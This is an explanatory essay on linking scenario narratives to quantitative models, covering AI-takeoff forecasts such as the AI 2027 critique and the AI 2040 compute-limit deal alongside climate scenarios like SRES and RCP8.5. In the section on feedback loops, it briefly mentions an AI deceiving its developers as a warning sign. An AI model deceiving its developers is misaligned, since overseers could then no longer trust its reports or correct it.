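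Scoring also takes a lot of time. The example needed 12 scores, but the Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions would need 144. A typical study has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do the work. It played five experts on Germany's energy transition, with instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which gives over 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. Human experts would need 63 hours to do the scoring at two minutes a score.

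The simulated panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then ran the analysis 10,000 times, randomly altering the scores with a standard deviation that rose from 0.2 points at the highest confidence to 1.5 at the lowest. They kept a record of the whole discussion, more than 250,000 words, which few human panels do, so a critic can look up the argument behind any score.

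The random changes show whether a result survives small errors in the scores, but they don't test the worldview behind the scores, because small changes around +2 will seldom produce −2. The five simulated experts also share one model's training, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could simulate the different experts, which would help if those models really differ. To save effort, human experts could score only the ten or so links that matter most and leave the rest to the AI.

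Ross and Ross also warn that a combination can be consistent by this measure and still make a poor story. In the pathway that their simulated stakeholders chose, Germany tightens its climate policy in 2045 because of a random step in the simulation, so a writer would have to invent a reason for it.

### Does the model do what its authors say?

A team that couples a story to a model inherits the model's faults, and few readers look at the code. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* mostly covers the simpler of the forecast's two methods, which extends METR's trend in task length.

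#### The accelerating curve

The forecasters gave a little under half of their probability to a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. They started from tasks of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Leaving out any speedup from AI-assisted research, the task length after t months is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After two years, AI can do tasks that take a person 38 hours, and after three years, tasks that take about five working years. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the figures would be 10 hours and 64 hours. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5/0.1), at which point the formula gives an infinite task length.

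As titotal pointed out, the date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting task length. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder needs a task length of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. The curve reaches that length in 37 months from a start of 15 minutes, and in 45 months from a start of 15 nanoseconds. Lowering the start by a factor of 60 billion delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. With steady doubling, the delay would be 13 years. A Reddit user had tried 15 nanoseconds in the forecasters' simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035.

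The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues against changing only the starting length. If doublings speed up as AI improves, an AI that can handle only nanosecond tasks must be on a much earlier and slower part of the curve, so a user who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling time. With both changes, a start of 15 nanoseconds delays the superhuman coder by about 160 years instead of eight months.

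This answers the objection well, but it is a problem for anyone adapting the model to a story. The two inputs belong together, yet the code let users change them separately, so even a realistic correction to one goes wrong if the other stays fixed. Halving the starting length to 7.5 minutes delays the superhuman coder by less than a month if the user changes nothing else, but by five months if the user also adjusts the doubling time. A modeller who passes a model on to writers should tell them which settings have to be changed together.

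The choice of curve is harder to defend. titotal fitted another accelerating curve with three adjustable numbers to METR's data, and it matched the past about as well as a fitted version of the forecasters' curve. By 2030, task length reaches infinity on the forecasters' type of curve and a few months on titotal's. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data and relies more on its argument that task length must eventually become infinite. It now thinks it should have given its accelerating curve more weight.

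#### The interpolation bug

titotal found the most consequential error by running the model backwards. The model multiplies the pace of AI research by a factor for the help that researchers get from AI. Extended into the past, this factor implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated in the same document that AI's help had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

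The cause was a bug in how the code filled in values between the present factor, about 1.1, and the factor for a superhuman coder, 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. For past dates, the code's factor also fell below 1, which would mean AI had slowed researchers down.

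Fixing this bug alone delays the model's median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. The AI Futures Project also corrected other problems that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had reported, and a few that it found itself. Together, the changes move the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group paid each critic $500.

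The corrected model also fits METR's past data better if task length follows the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project attributes this largely to luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publishing. It writes that it would have noticed the bug if it had done so.

The model wrongly omitted diminishing returns to research, but its code worked as intended. Comparing the code with its description can't reveal this kind of error, so someone also has to question the equations.

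#### A graph that did not come from the model

A panel beside the *AI 2027* story showed a curve of task lengths, with a caption describing each doubling as 15 percent easier than the last, but the model used 10 percent. When titotal asked about this, Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the model and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. He then plotted real model runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the published curve was not representative of them.

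Months later, the AI Futures Project found that the curve did not match its caption either. The code had applied the 15 percent to doublings of the logarithm of task length instead of doublings of task length.

Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had meanwhile publicly compared new AI models with this curve and found that they fitted it, which Kokotajlo presented as early, weak evidence for the forecast. The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake made its case look weaker than it was, because the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run, so the new results would have exceeded the real forecast. That seems right, but it was also luck, since nobody could have known the direction of the error until someone plotted the real runs.

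The description of the second forecasting method also differed from its code. The forecasters fitted a curve to scores on METR's RE-Bench test to estimate when AI would match the best human score, but the simulation didn't use the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a date range by hand. Lifland's ran to January 2031, while the fitted curve's 80 percent range ended in early 2027. titotal first called the description a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the forecast did list the ranges. The AI Futures Project accepted that its description had been unclear and rewrote it.

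#### How much the critique changes

titotal concludes that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, and in the group's view a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but considers titotal too strict in several places about how closely a model must match past data.

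One outsider, working in spare time on about 300 lines of code, found an error that shifted the forecast by nine months. For coupling, that matters more than the exact standard. The forecasters had the code first and could have found the error themselves. Before a team attaches a model to a story, somebody who didn't write the code should run it backwards for a few years and try some absurd inputs. The team should also produce every published graph directly from the model.

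### Do the totals add up?

A story has to be consistent about where its money comes from. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a story in which AI causes an economic slump in 2028. Such a slump requires spending to fall short of what companies can produce, and simple accounting shows what else that shortfall implies.

Suppose an economy without foreign trade produces and sells goods worth 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and company owners receive 40. Both groups spend all of it, the owners partly on new buildings and machines. AI then lets companies produce 110 while paying only 50 in wages. If the companies sell everything, the owners' income rises to 60. But workers can buy only 50, so the owners have to buy the other 60. If they spend just 45, total sales are 95, and the owners' income is 45 instead of 60.

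A story can have a collapse in spending or record sales and profits, but not both at once. An author who wants the collapse has to explain why owners neither spend nor invest their gains, and why lower interest rates, tax cuts or government spending don't make up for the lost spending. A banking crisis or a deadlocked parliament might explain this, but then the collapse depends on that as much as on AI.

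The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario raises the opposite question of whether people can afford everything they buy. If American GDP without AI is 100 in 2030, workers receive about 60 with or without AI, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 73. The owners invest heavily, and the capital stock becomes 56 percent larger than without AI. If capital is worth twice a year's GDP, the additional capital costs about 113.

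The additional output is much smaller. GDP is 32 percent higher by the start of 2030, three and a half years after the scenario begins. If that gain builds steadily, the extra output totals about 57 over the whole period. The scenario's total is probably lower because much of the growth comes in the last year. Even if Americans invested all of the extra output, they would need about another 16 a year, which would have to come from consuming less or borrowing from abroad. The model's rule for capital sets how much investors supply at a given return but doesn't account for what anyone gives up to fund it.

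This result depends on the assumed value of capital. If capital is worth only one year's GDP, the extra output just about pays for it. But a writer who uses the scenario's figures should decide who is saving or lending, because cutting consumption for three years during an AI boom, or borrowing on that scale from rivals, would change a country's politics.

Physical totals need the same care, as the worked example showed for chips and electricity. Stories with several AI companies are especially likely to count the same chips twice. In that example, two companies that both kept up OpenAI's recent growth would need every AI chip sold by the end of 2029.

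### Leaving the model free to disagree

A model can contradict a story only if the modellers haven't built the story's conclusions into it. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite a study of Britain's electricity networks in which the researchers could have forced their model to reproduce their storylines exactly. They chose not to, because the model would then have been "an illustrative tool, rather than an interrogative one".

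Researchers studying Portugal's energy future found a practical way to keep the two apart. They wrote each storyline in two parts, one social and economic and the other an energy profile. They fed only the first part into their energy model, then compared the results with the energy profile and looked for the reasons for any differences.

Writers of a takeoff story could do the same by giving the modeller each company's chips and staff, but not the date of superintelligence. *AI 2027* was partly like this, because its takeoff model could contradict the story's later milestones, but not its date for the superhuman coder.

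A disagreement between the story and the model doesn't show which one is wrong. Several of the energy researchers warn against automatically blaming the story, since the model may leave out exactly what the story's writers had in mind.

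## Feeding model results back into the story

Even when a story and a model no longer contradict each other, people in the story would react to the outcomes the model projects. If the model projects 12 percent unemployment in 2030, voters and ministers would notice the rise well before then, and some would act. Their actions would change the model's inputs, so the team has to run it again.

An invented example shows how far off an estimate can be when model results aren't fed back into the story. A company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and each doubling of its compute raises its revenue by 41 percent, a factor of 2^0.5. A government grant then doubles its compute. The extra revenue buys 41 percent more compute, which raises revenue by another 19 percent, and so on, until compute levels off at four times its starting amount. A team that counted only the grant would estimate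 that compute had only doubled.

If doubling compute multiplies revenue by 2^a, the grant ends up multiplying compute by 2^(1/(1 − a)). When a is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, and how fast compute grows depends on delays such as the two years it takes to build a large data centre. Running the model forward in steps of perhaps six months is therefore safer. After each step, people playing the companies and governments decide what to do based on the results, and the modellers change the inputs for the next step.

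Feeding results back into the story matters most for political reactions, because they can come suddenly. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. If the government responds by limiting AI use to 40 percent of the work AI could affect, instead of 60 percent, the direct productivity gain falls by about a third. Unemployment also falls, which weakens the case for the limit, and the next government might lift it.

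### Which feedbacks the models include

Five feedback loops matter for most takeoff stories. The earliest to be foreseen was AI speeding up AI research, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good predicted in the 1950s and 60s, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The table compares four models, including the Full Takeoff Model that Davidson published through Open Philanthropy in 2023.

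| Feedback | AI Futures Model | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises output, which pays for more AI | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: more capital, but no better AI |
| AI speeds up research on AI software | Yes | Yes | Only through higher spending | No |
| AI improves chip design and production | No | Yes, through hardware research | Only through higher spending | No |
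| Job losses change politics | No | No | No | No |
| Warning signs lead to regulation | No | No | No | No |

The Anthropic Institute's model calculates job losses, which a writer can use as a starting point for deciding how voters react. None of the four models provides a starting point for warning signs, such as an AI deceiving its developers.

Growth can also push politics in opposite directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, expects governments to face tens of trillions of dollars' worth of industry pressure against regulation and enormous public pressure for it. A story that includes only the public pressure will probably have regulation arrive too early.

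Forecasters sometimes add a missing feedback by hand. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Brendan Halstead wanted to allow for AI speeding up chip research and production, so he capped the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The cap in each simulation was two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of having a six-month minimum, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

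This is quick and easy to explain, but it changes only the date. In a run shortened from eight years to two, the model doesn't show where the extra chips came from, who owns them or how much electricity they use, and a writer needs all three.

The feedback from revenue to compute should be easier to add. The August model can already estimate the leading company's revenue from its AI's capability, but that revenue doesn't affect compute, which follows a series set in advance. Halstead noted that nobody had updated the input series since December 2025 and that he now expected more investment than it assumed. A team could take revenue from one run, decide how much of it the company would spend on compute, change the series and run the model again.

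### Growth as if warming did no damage

Climate modellers left a central feedback out of the economic projections for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which include no damage from heat, floods, failed harvests or any other effect of climate change. In SSP5, the average person's income in 2100 is 12 times its 2010 level, even though the high-emission pathway usually paired with it leads to about 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century, according to the IPCC's 2021 best estimate.

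The projections left out climate damage for a good reason. Researchers who estimate the damage need an undamaged economy to compare with, and they would count the damage twice if the projections already included it. But the omission is a problem when someone uses the projections to describe how rich a hot world would be. A damaged economy would have less money for flood defences. It would also burn less fuel, and a country that kept losing harvests might cut emissions sooner, so leaving out damage can make both projected income and emissions too high.

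The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, needed estimates of those damages for its own scenarios, which banks use to test whether they could withstand climate change and climate policy. Early editions used a fairly low estimate. In November 2024, the NGFS switched to a much higher one from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in *Nature* that April.

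Kotz and his co-authors studied how temperature and rainfall affected growth in more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years. They estimated that by mid-century, world income would be 19 percent lower than it would be without further climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. Emission cuts would make little difference to that figure, because the warming behind it was already unavoidable.

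Other economists found that much of the result came from Uzbekistan, whose data for the late 1990s contained implausibly large swings in output. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that leaving Uzbekistan out cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Another critic, Christof Schötz, objected that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so the data contained less independent evidence than the original analysis assumed.

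Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the Uzbek data and changed their statistical method. Their new estimate of the mid-century loss was 17 percent, with a range of 6 to 31 percent. The central figure had hardly changed, but the low end of the range had fallen by almost half. Removing Uzbekistan from the original analysis gave a far smaller loss, so the new central figure depended on the new method. *Nature* retracted the article in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

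By then, banks had been using the estimate in their risk calculations for a year through the NGFS scenarios. The NGFS warns that its damage estimates are uncertain, but that is little help to a bank that has to use a single number. It is safer to make the strength of each feedback a separate setting, so that anyone can change it without rebuilding the scenario, and to publish results with the feedback off, weak and strong.

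AI forecasters have reason to copy this, because they have even less evidence on feedbacks. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress is based on mostly unpublished data from one company, and it already affects several forecasts.

### Carbon removal without a story

Climate modellers also made the opposite mistake. A result went into policy without anyone working out what people would have to do to achieve it. Integrated assessment models usually calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. From the late 2000s, many of them met strict targets with very large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, mainly by growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground.

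Much of the reason is that the models count future costs for less than present ones, often by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a $200 cost for removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 counts in 2020 as $200/1.05^60, or about $11. When the target covers only the end of the century, a tonne removed in 2080 makes up for a tonne emitted in 2020, so the cheapest solution postpones any cut that costs more than $11 a tonne and relies on removal instead.

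Sabine Fuss and colleagues reported in *Betting on negative emissions* (2014) that the IPCC's fifth assessment included 116 scenarios likely to keep warming below two degrees. In 101 of them, the world removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted at some point after 2050. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticised this reliance on removal in 2016, estimating that the bioenergy crops would need one to two times the area of India. The first large bioenergy plant with carbon capture, at an ethanol refinery in Illinois, began storing up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2017, while the scenarios relied on storing billions.

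The modellers had been asked how to meet the target at the lowest cost, and they had answered that question. Anyone writing a storyline would also have had to explain whose farmland would be used for the crops, who would pay for a service that benefits the whole world, and why a government in 2070 would keep a promise made fifty years earlier. Without good answers, governments could put off emissions cuts by counting on removal that might never happen.

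Something similar could happen with AI if a model showed that limiting compute buys several years, and officials adopted the limit without asking who would enforce it. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. It thinks most AI policy proposals fail that test. *AI 2040* applies the test to the group's own proposal.

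### The deal in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, and *AI 2040* estimates that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander summarises the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), but he contributed some of the scenario's text, so his account isn't independent.

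The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training AI there, under a capability limit that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, and use them to work on making superintelligence safe.

The scenario has about 17 supplements, including a takeoff forecast of how fast AI would improve under the deal. The economic material consists of a general supplement, one on compute, and an interactive tool for exploring growth. Other supplements cover secret AI projects and how long such a deal might last.

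#### What a compute limit does to takeoff

Research for *AI 2040* first led the AI Futures Project to add training time to its takeoff model, the change it released in August. Leaving out training time matters little when chips are plentiful, but it hides much of a compute limit's effect. A training run that takes four months would take 40 months on a tenth of the chips, unless the company settled for a smaller model. The group thinks the change also improved its ordinary takeoff forecasts.

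The main result is the AI Futures Project's estimate that with a tenth of the compute for AI research, the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be six times slower. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times slower, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, the rule gives a rough idea of how strict a limit has to be. Stretching a one-year intelligence explosion to ten years would take a 19-fold cut in research compute, with a range from 13-fold at the optimistic end to 69-fold at the pessimistic end.

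A limit on chips may also fail to stop the explosion if the software feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility, and *AI 2040* restricts software research as well as chips because of it.

The same rule can be used to estimate how fast a secret project could move. In Alexander's summary, inspectors find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, and hides 1.5 percent of that, the hidden chips amount to 0.18 percent of the world's total. That is 1/47 of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. An explosion that takes one year with OpenAI's share would then take about 20 years with the hidden chips, with a range of 8 to 33. This roughly agrees with the supplement's conclusion, which Alexander gives as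 more than a decade.

The check leaves out several things. Hidden chips wear out, which would slow the project. But under the deal all AI research is public, so the secret project would get everyone else's better algorithms. Larsen writes that the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

The length of the slowdown also matters politically, because a longer deal is more likely to collapse before it ends. If we assume, for illustration, a 5 percent risk of collapse each year, the deal has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty. A stricter limit allows more time for safety research, but the deal also has to last longer.

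A collapse could be worse than never having had a deal. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's objection that *AI 2040* piles up "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world keeps building data centres but keeps most of their compute away from research that would cause an intelligence explosion. If the rules broke down, companies could quickly switch that compute to the research. By the sixfold rule, progress that would take five years on a tenth of the compute would take ten months on all of it. Larsen suggests writing a version of the scenario that limits compute more and algorithms less, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce.

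#### Two hundred times the output

In the economic model, world output rises 200-fold during the 2030s. The footnote with this figure contains the misprint mentioned earlier, but it also puts the rise in the average person's real wealth at "about 200x", partly because the population hardly grows, so 200-fold is almost certainly the intended figure. The only source for it so far is a reader's quotation under the AI Futures Project's announcement, so anyone using it should first check the footnote itself and the growth tool.

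A 200-fold rise in output over ten years means average growth of 70 percent a year (1.70^10 ≈ 200). Growth is unlikely to be even. If output grows 10 percent a year from 2030 through 2032, it has to slightly more than double in each of the next seven years. That fits Astral Codex Ten's description of double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth.

Physical work is the obvious obstacle. The earlier worked example assumes that the world has two billion physical workers and that each robot does the work of three. On those assumptions, a 200-fold rise in output takes about 130 billion robots. Factories that make 10 million robots a year at the start of 2033 and double production every six months would have made 118 billion by the end of 2039. If production doubles only once a year, they would have made fewer than 2 billion, and output would be about four times its starting level. Robots much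 more productive than people, or new technology, could make up the shortfall. Even so, the deal limits robot production, so a story with this growth rate needs an explanation of how output grows so fast despite the limit.

The scenario's household income figures raise a similar question. As AIs take over most white-collar jobs, the government pays each citizen a dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. It rises 64-fold in those two years, while an economy that slightly more than doubles each year grows about fourfold. The dividend can rise faster because the government ties it to compute instead of output.

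But the economy still has to produce what people buy with the dividend. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans costs $544 trillion. On the uneven growth path above, world output in 2035 would be about $1,400 trillion, and a quarter of that, roughly America's share today, is $350 trillion. So unless growth comes earlier or America's share is much larger, the dividend costs more than the country produces. The gap may also come from how the dividend is adjusted for falling prices, which would be another case of a story and a model using different units.

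Larsen calls the economic model "relatively scrappy" and says the team aren't economists. Many economists would reject the model's result outright. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, yet consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth for advanced economies, which would make an economy about 1.5 or 1.6 times as large after ten years.

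*AI 2040*'s plot should therefore be tested with both growth rates. The takeoff half might still work with slow growth, since inspecting data centres doesn't require a richer world, but the dividend would be hard to fund. At 4.5 percent growth from 2026, the first payment of $25,000 per person would take about a fifth of American output in 2033, and a 64-fold increase would be impossible. Voters who had lost their jobs might then turn against the deal.

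#### What the growth does to the plot

Fast growth does affect the scenario's plot. If the United States grew 150 percent a year and China 100 percent, the American economy's size relative to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). China could hardly accept that, so the governments in the scenario confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. An author who reported growth in a side panel without letting it affect the plot would probably have missed this consequence.

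American politics gets less attention. Alexander explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably and cheat when it benefits them. This is a fair way to show what a policy could achieve, and the AI Futures Project presents the deal as a recommendation and only its effects as predictions. But this approach leaves out how job losses and growth would affect politics in the country where most of the AI companies are.

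One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility that Washington would take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal power to do so and that the candidate with the simplest answer would win an election about AI. The economic model strengthens this objection, because companies that can multiply a country's output many times over are far more tempting to seize.

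## Saying how likely a scenario is and what it is for

Anyone who wants to act on a scenario such as *AI 2040* needs to know how likely it is and what it is for. An author may expect a future, recommend it, or describe it only to test a plan. Climate researchers have disagreed since 2000 about whether to give their scenarios probabilities.

### The dispute over SRES

The SRES team decided at the outset not to assign probabilities to its scenarios. The IPCC told users that no scenario was the most likely or the "best guess", and that even the distribution of the 40 scenarios didn't show which emissions were more probable. One reason was that the team started from storylines, a method used by the oil company Shell that usually avoids numerical probabilities. The IPCC also argued that societies are too poorly understood for anyone to predict their emissions, so scenarios could only be alternative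 images of the future.

Critics thought this left out what policymakers most needed. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, they asked how likely it was that yearly emissions in 2100 would exceed the 30 billion tonnes of carbon in scenario A2 or fall below the 5.2 billion in B1. The SRES organisers replied that their main scenarios were all "equally sound". They denied that this meant "equally likely", but didn't explain what it did mean.

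Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected that if experts gave no probabilities, readers would make up their own, without experts' methods for reducing bias. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon did this. They needed probabilities for their 2001 estimate of future warming, so they treated 35 of the SRES scenarios as equally likely. The IPCC (2007) called this the most controversial assumption in their study. Equal weighting makes a storyline more probable whenever modellers write another scenario for it.

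An example that Schneider (2003) presented to the US Senate shows how much the choice matters. He combined two versions of the A1 world, one that relies on fossil fuels and one that develops clean technology, with three estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In the fossil-fuel version, warming passes 3.5°C by 2100 even with the median estimate, so the chance of passing it is at least 50 percent. In the clean version, warming passes 3.5°C only with the highest estimate, which has a 10 percent chance of being too low, so the chance is at least 10 percent.

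A reader who considers the two versions equally likely gets an overall chance of at least 30 percent (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%). One who gives the clean version a 90 percent chance gets at least 14 percent. Schneider pointed out that his example had no single answer without probabilities for the scenarios, and he called for researchers to supply them next.

Investors have the same difficulty. The EDHEC Climate Institute notes that the price of an asset depends on the average of its possible future earnings, which nobody can calculate without knowing how likely each outcome is.

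#### The case against probabilities

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on SRES, replied to Schneider in 2001. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, such as how often a river floods, but the 21st century will happen only once, and people can change its course in response to what they read about it. The IPCC (2007) summarises their position as a claim about "deep uncertainty", in which probabilities elicited from experts may misrepresent what those experts know.

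In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) developed this into an alternative. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different inputs are, or how to value the results. They accept probabilities for physical quantities such as the climate's response to carbon dioxide, which researchers can estimate from temperature records going back to 1856. Probabilities for population, technology and policy are harder to estimate because these factors affect one another, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

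Their alternative is to start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. As in scenario discovery, an analyst sorts model runs by outcome, here whether the policy works, and then asks how likely the failures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage if AI takeoff lasts less than a year. It's worth buying if the chance of such a takeoff is above 5 percent. Two forecasters who put that chance at 10 and 60 percent should both support the precaution despite their disagreement. If it cost $6 billion, the threshold would be 30 percent, and their disagreement would affect the decision.

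Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is in many ways more subjective than the usual one, because analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare. It works best when there is a precaution with few drawbacks. A government deciding whether to halt AI development risks large losses either way, and would have to judge the probabilities.

#### Where probabilities make sense

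*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that probabilities make most sense for a single number, such as emissions in 2100, and least for a detailed story. It's easy to say whether emissions exceeded 20 billion tonnes, but much harder to say whether the world turned out to be "A2", which has no clear boundary. Where exact probabilities are impossible, authors can still write that one scenario is more likely than another.

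The report gives less weight to the argument that users should judge the probabilities themselves. A company that helps write its own scenarios can question every assumption, but the thousands of people who download a dataset can't. The scenario writers usually know more than these users do, so leaving out probabilities withholds information that users need.

By this standard, SRES should have given probabilities for ranges of emissions but not for its storylines. The team developed the numbers much further than the stories, and most users took only the emissions figures. The same approach would suit a takeoff scenario, which can give a probability that a company automates its coding by 2028 without giving one for the whole plot.

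The IPCC still doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, but its authors have opinions about how likely the scenarios are. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* surveyed 211 IPCC authors. Most doubted that the world would meet the Paris temperature targets, though they were more optimistic about reaching net zero carbon dioxide emissions later in the century. Authors with extreme views also overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with them, a mistake that a group can't notice if its members never compare their probabilities.

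### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The history of RCP8.5 shows what can happen to a scenario without a stated likelihood. Keywan Riahi and colleagues at IIASA built it as the highest of the four concentration pathways. It has a population of 12 billion in 2100, slow income growth and little improvement in energy efficiency. Its emissions are near the 90th percentile of the no-climate-policy scenarios published by then.

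The confusion about the purpose of RCP8.5 started early. In 2011, Riahi and colleagues described it as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". It was also the only one of the four RCPs without any climate policy, which made it an obvious choice for researchers who wanted to show what would happen if governments did nothing. It also suited climate modellers, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Many studies then presented its results as the world's expected future.

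Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that reaching such high emissions would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They rated the newer version of the scenario "highly unlikely" and thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. They also believed coal use had peaked in 2013. It has since risen slightly above that level, still far short of a fivefold increase.

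Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5, and they argued that RCP8.5 also best matched the emissions expected through mid-century under existing and announced policies. They considered it the most useful of the four scenarios for planning over the next few decades.

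Hausfather and Peters replied that two errors had cancelled out. Fossil fuel emissions had been lower than in RCP8.5, while estimated emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes had been higher. That weakens the defence, because the scenario's extreme warming comes from fossil fuels. The comparison is also weak evidence about the end of the century, because the four pathways had hardly begun to separate by 2020. RCP2.6, the scenario with the least warming, was the second-best match to total emissions up to that year and was only about 7 percent too low.

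The next set of climate-model runs nevertheless kept a scenario at the same level, SSP5-8.5. In its 2021 report on those runs, the IPCC noted that changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely, in effect giving the scenario a rough probability after all. For the following round, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed a lower "high" scenario. They judged that cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends had made the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible.

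RCP8.5 was still useful for some purposes. An engineer can use it to check whether a dam would survive extreme warming, which could also occur with lower emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected. *Global-Change Scenarios* had already explained why a scenario's use matters. People planning for the effects of climate change can reasonably give less weight to the highest emissions, since visible damage would probably lead governments to act. But officials deciding whether to act can't assume that action. If they did, they might conclude that no new policy was needed, even though the lower emissions they expected depended on one.

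### The Resources for the Future projections

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, took Schneider's side. In *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021), Kevin Rennert, Brian Prest and colleagues published probabilistic projections of population, economic growth and emissions up to 2300 to estimate the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimating that damage, like pricing an asset, requires averaging over many possible futures.

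Their method treats the three quantities differently:

1. A statistical model projects population from past trends in births, deaths and migration.
2. A second model projects incomes from the growth records of more than a hundred countries, and a small panel of experts adjusts the long-run results.
3. Another small panel estimates future emissions, including the effects of policies that its members expect governments to adopt. The experts give separate estimates for low, medium and high economic growth, so richer futures can have different emissions from poorer ones.

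Drawing repeatedly from these distributions produces 10,000 futures, each with its own path for all three quantities. The US Environmental Protection Agency used these futures for its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.

The expert panels are the weakest part of the Resources for the Future team's work, since about ten people can't represent all informed opinion. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, which uses a simple calibrated model instead, acknowledges that there is no consensus on the probability distribution of future emissions. But because the Resources for the Future team wrote down its assumptions, a critic can replace the experts' answers and recalculate the damage, which isn't possible when a reader treats RCP8.5 as the default without stating how likely they think it is.

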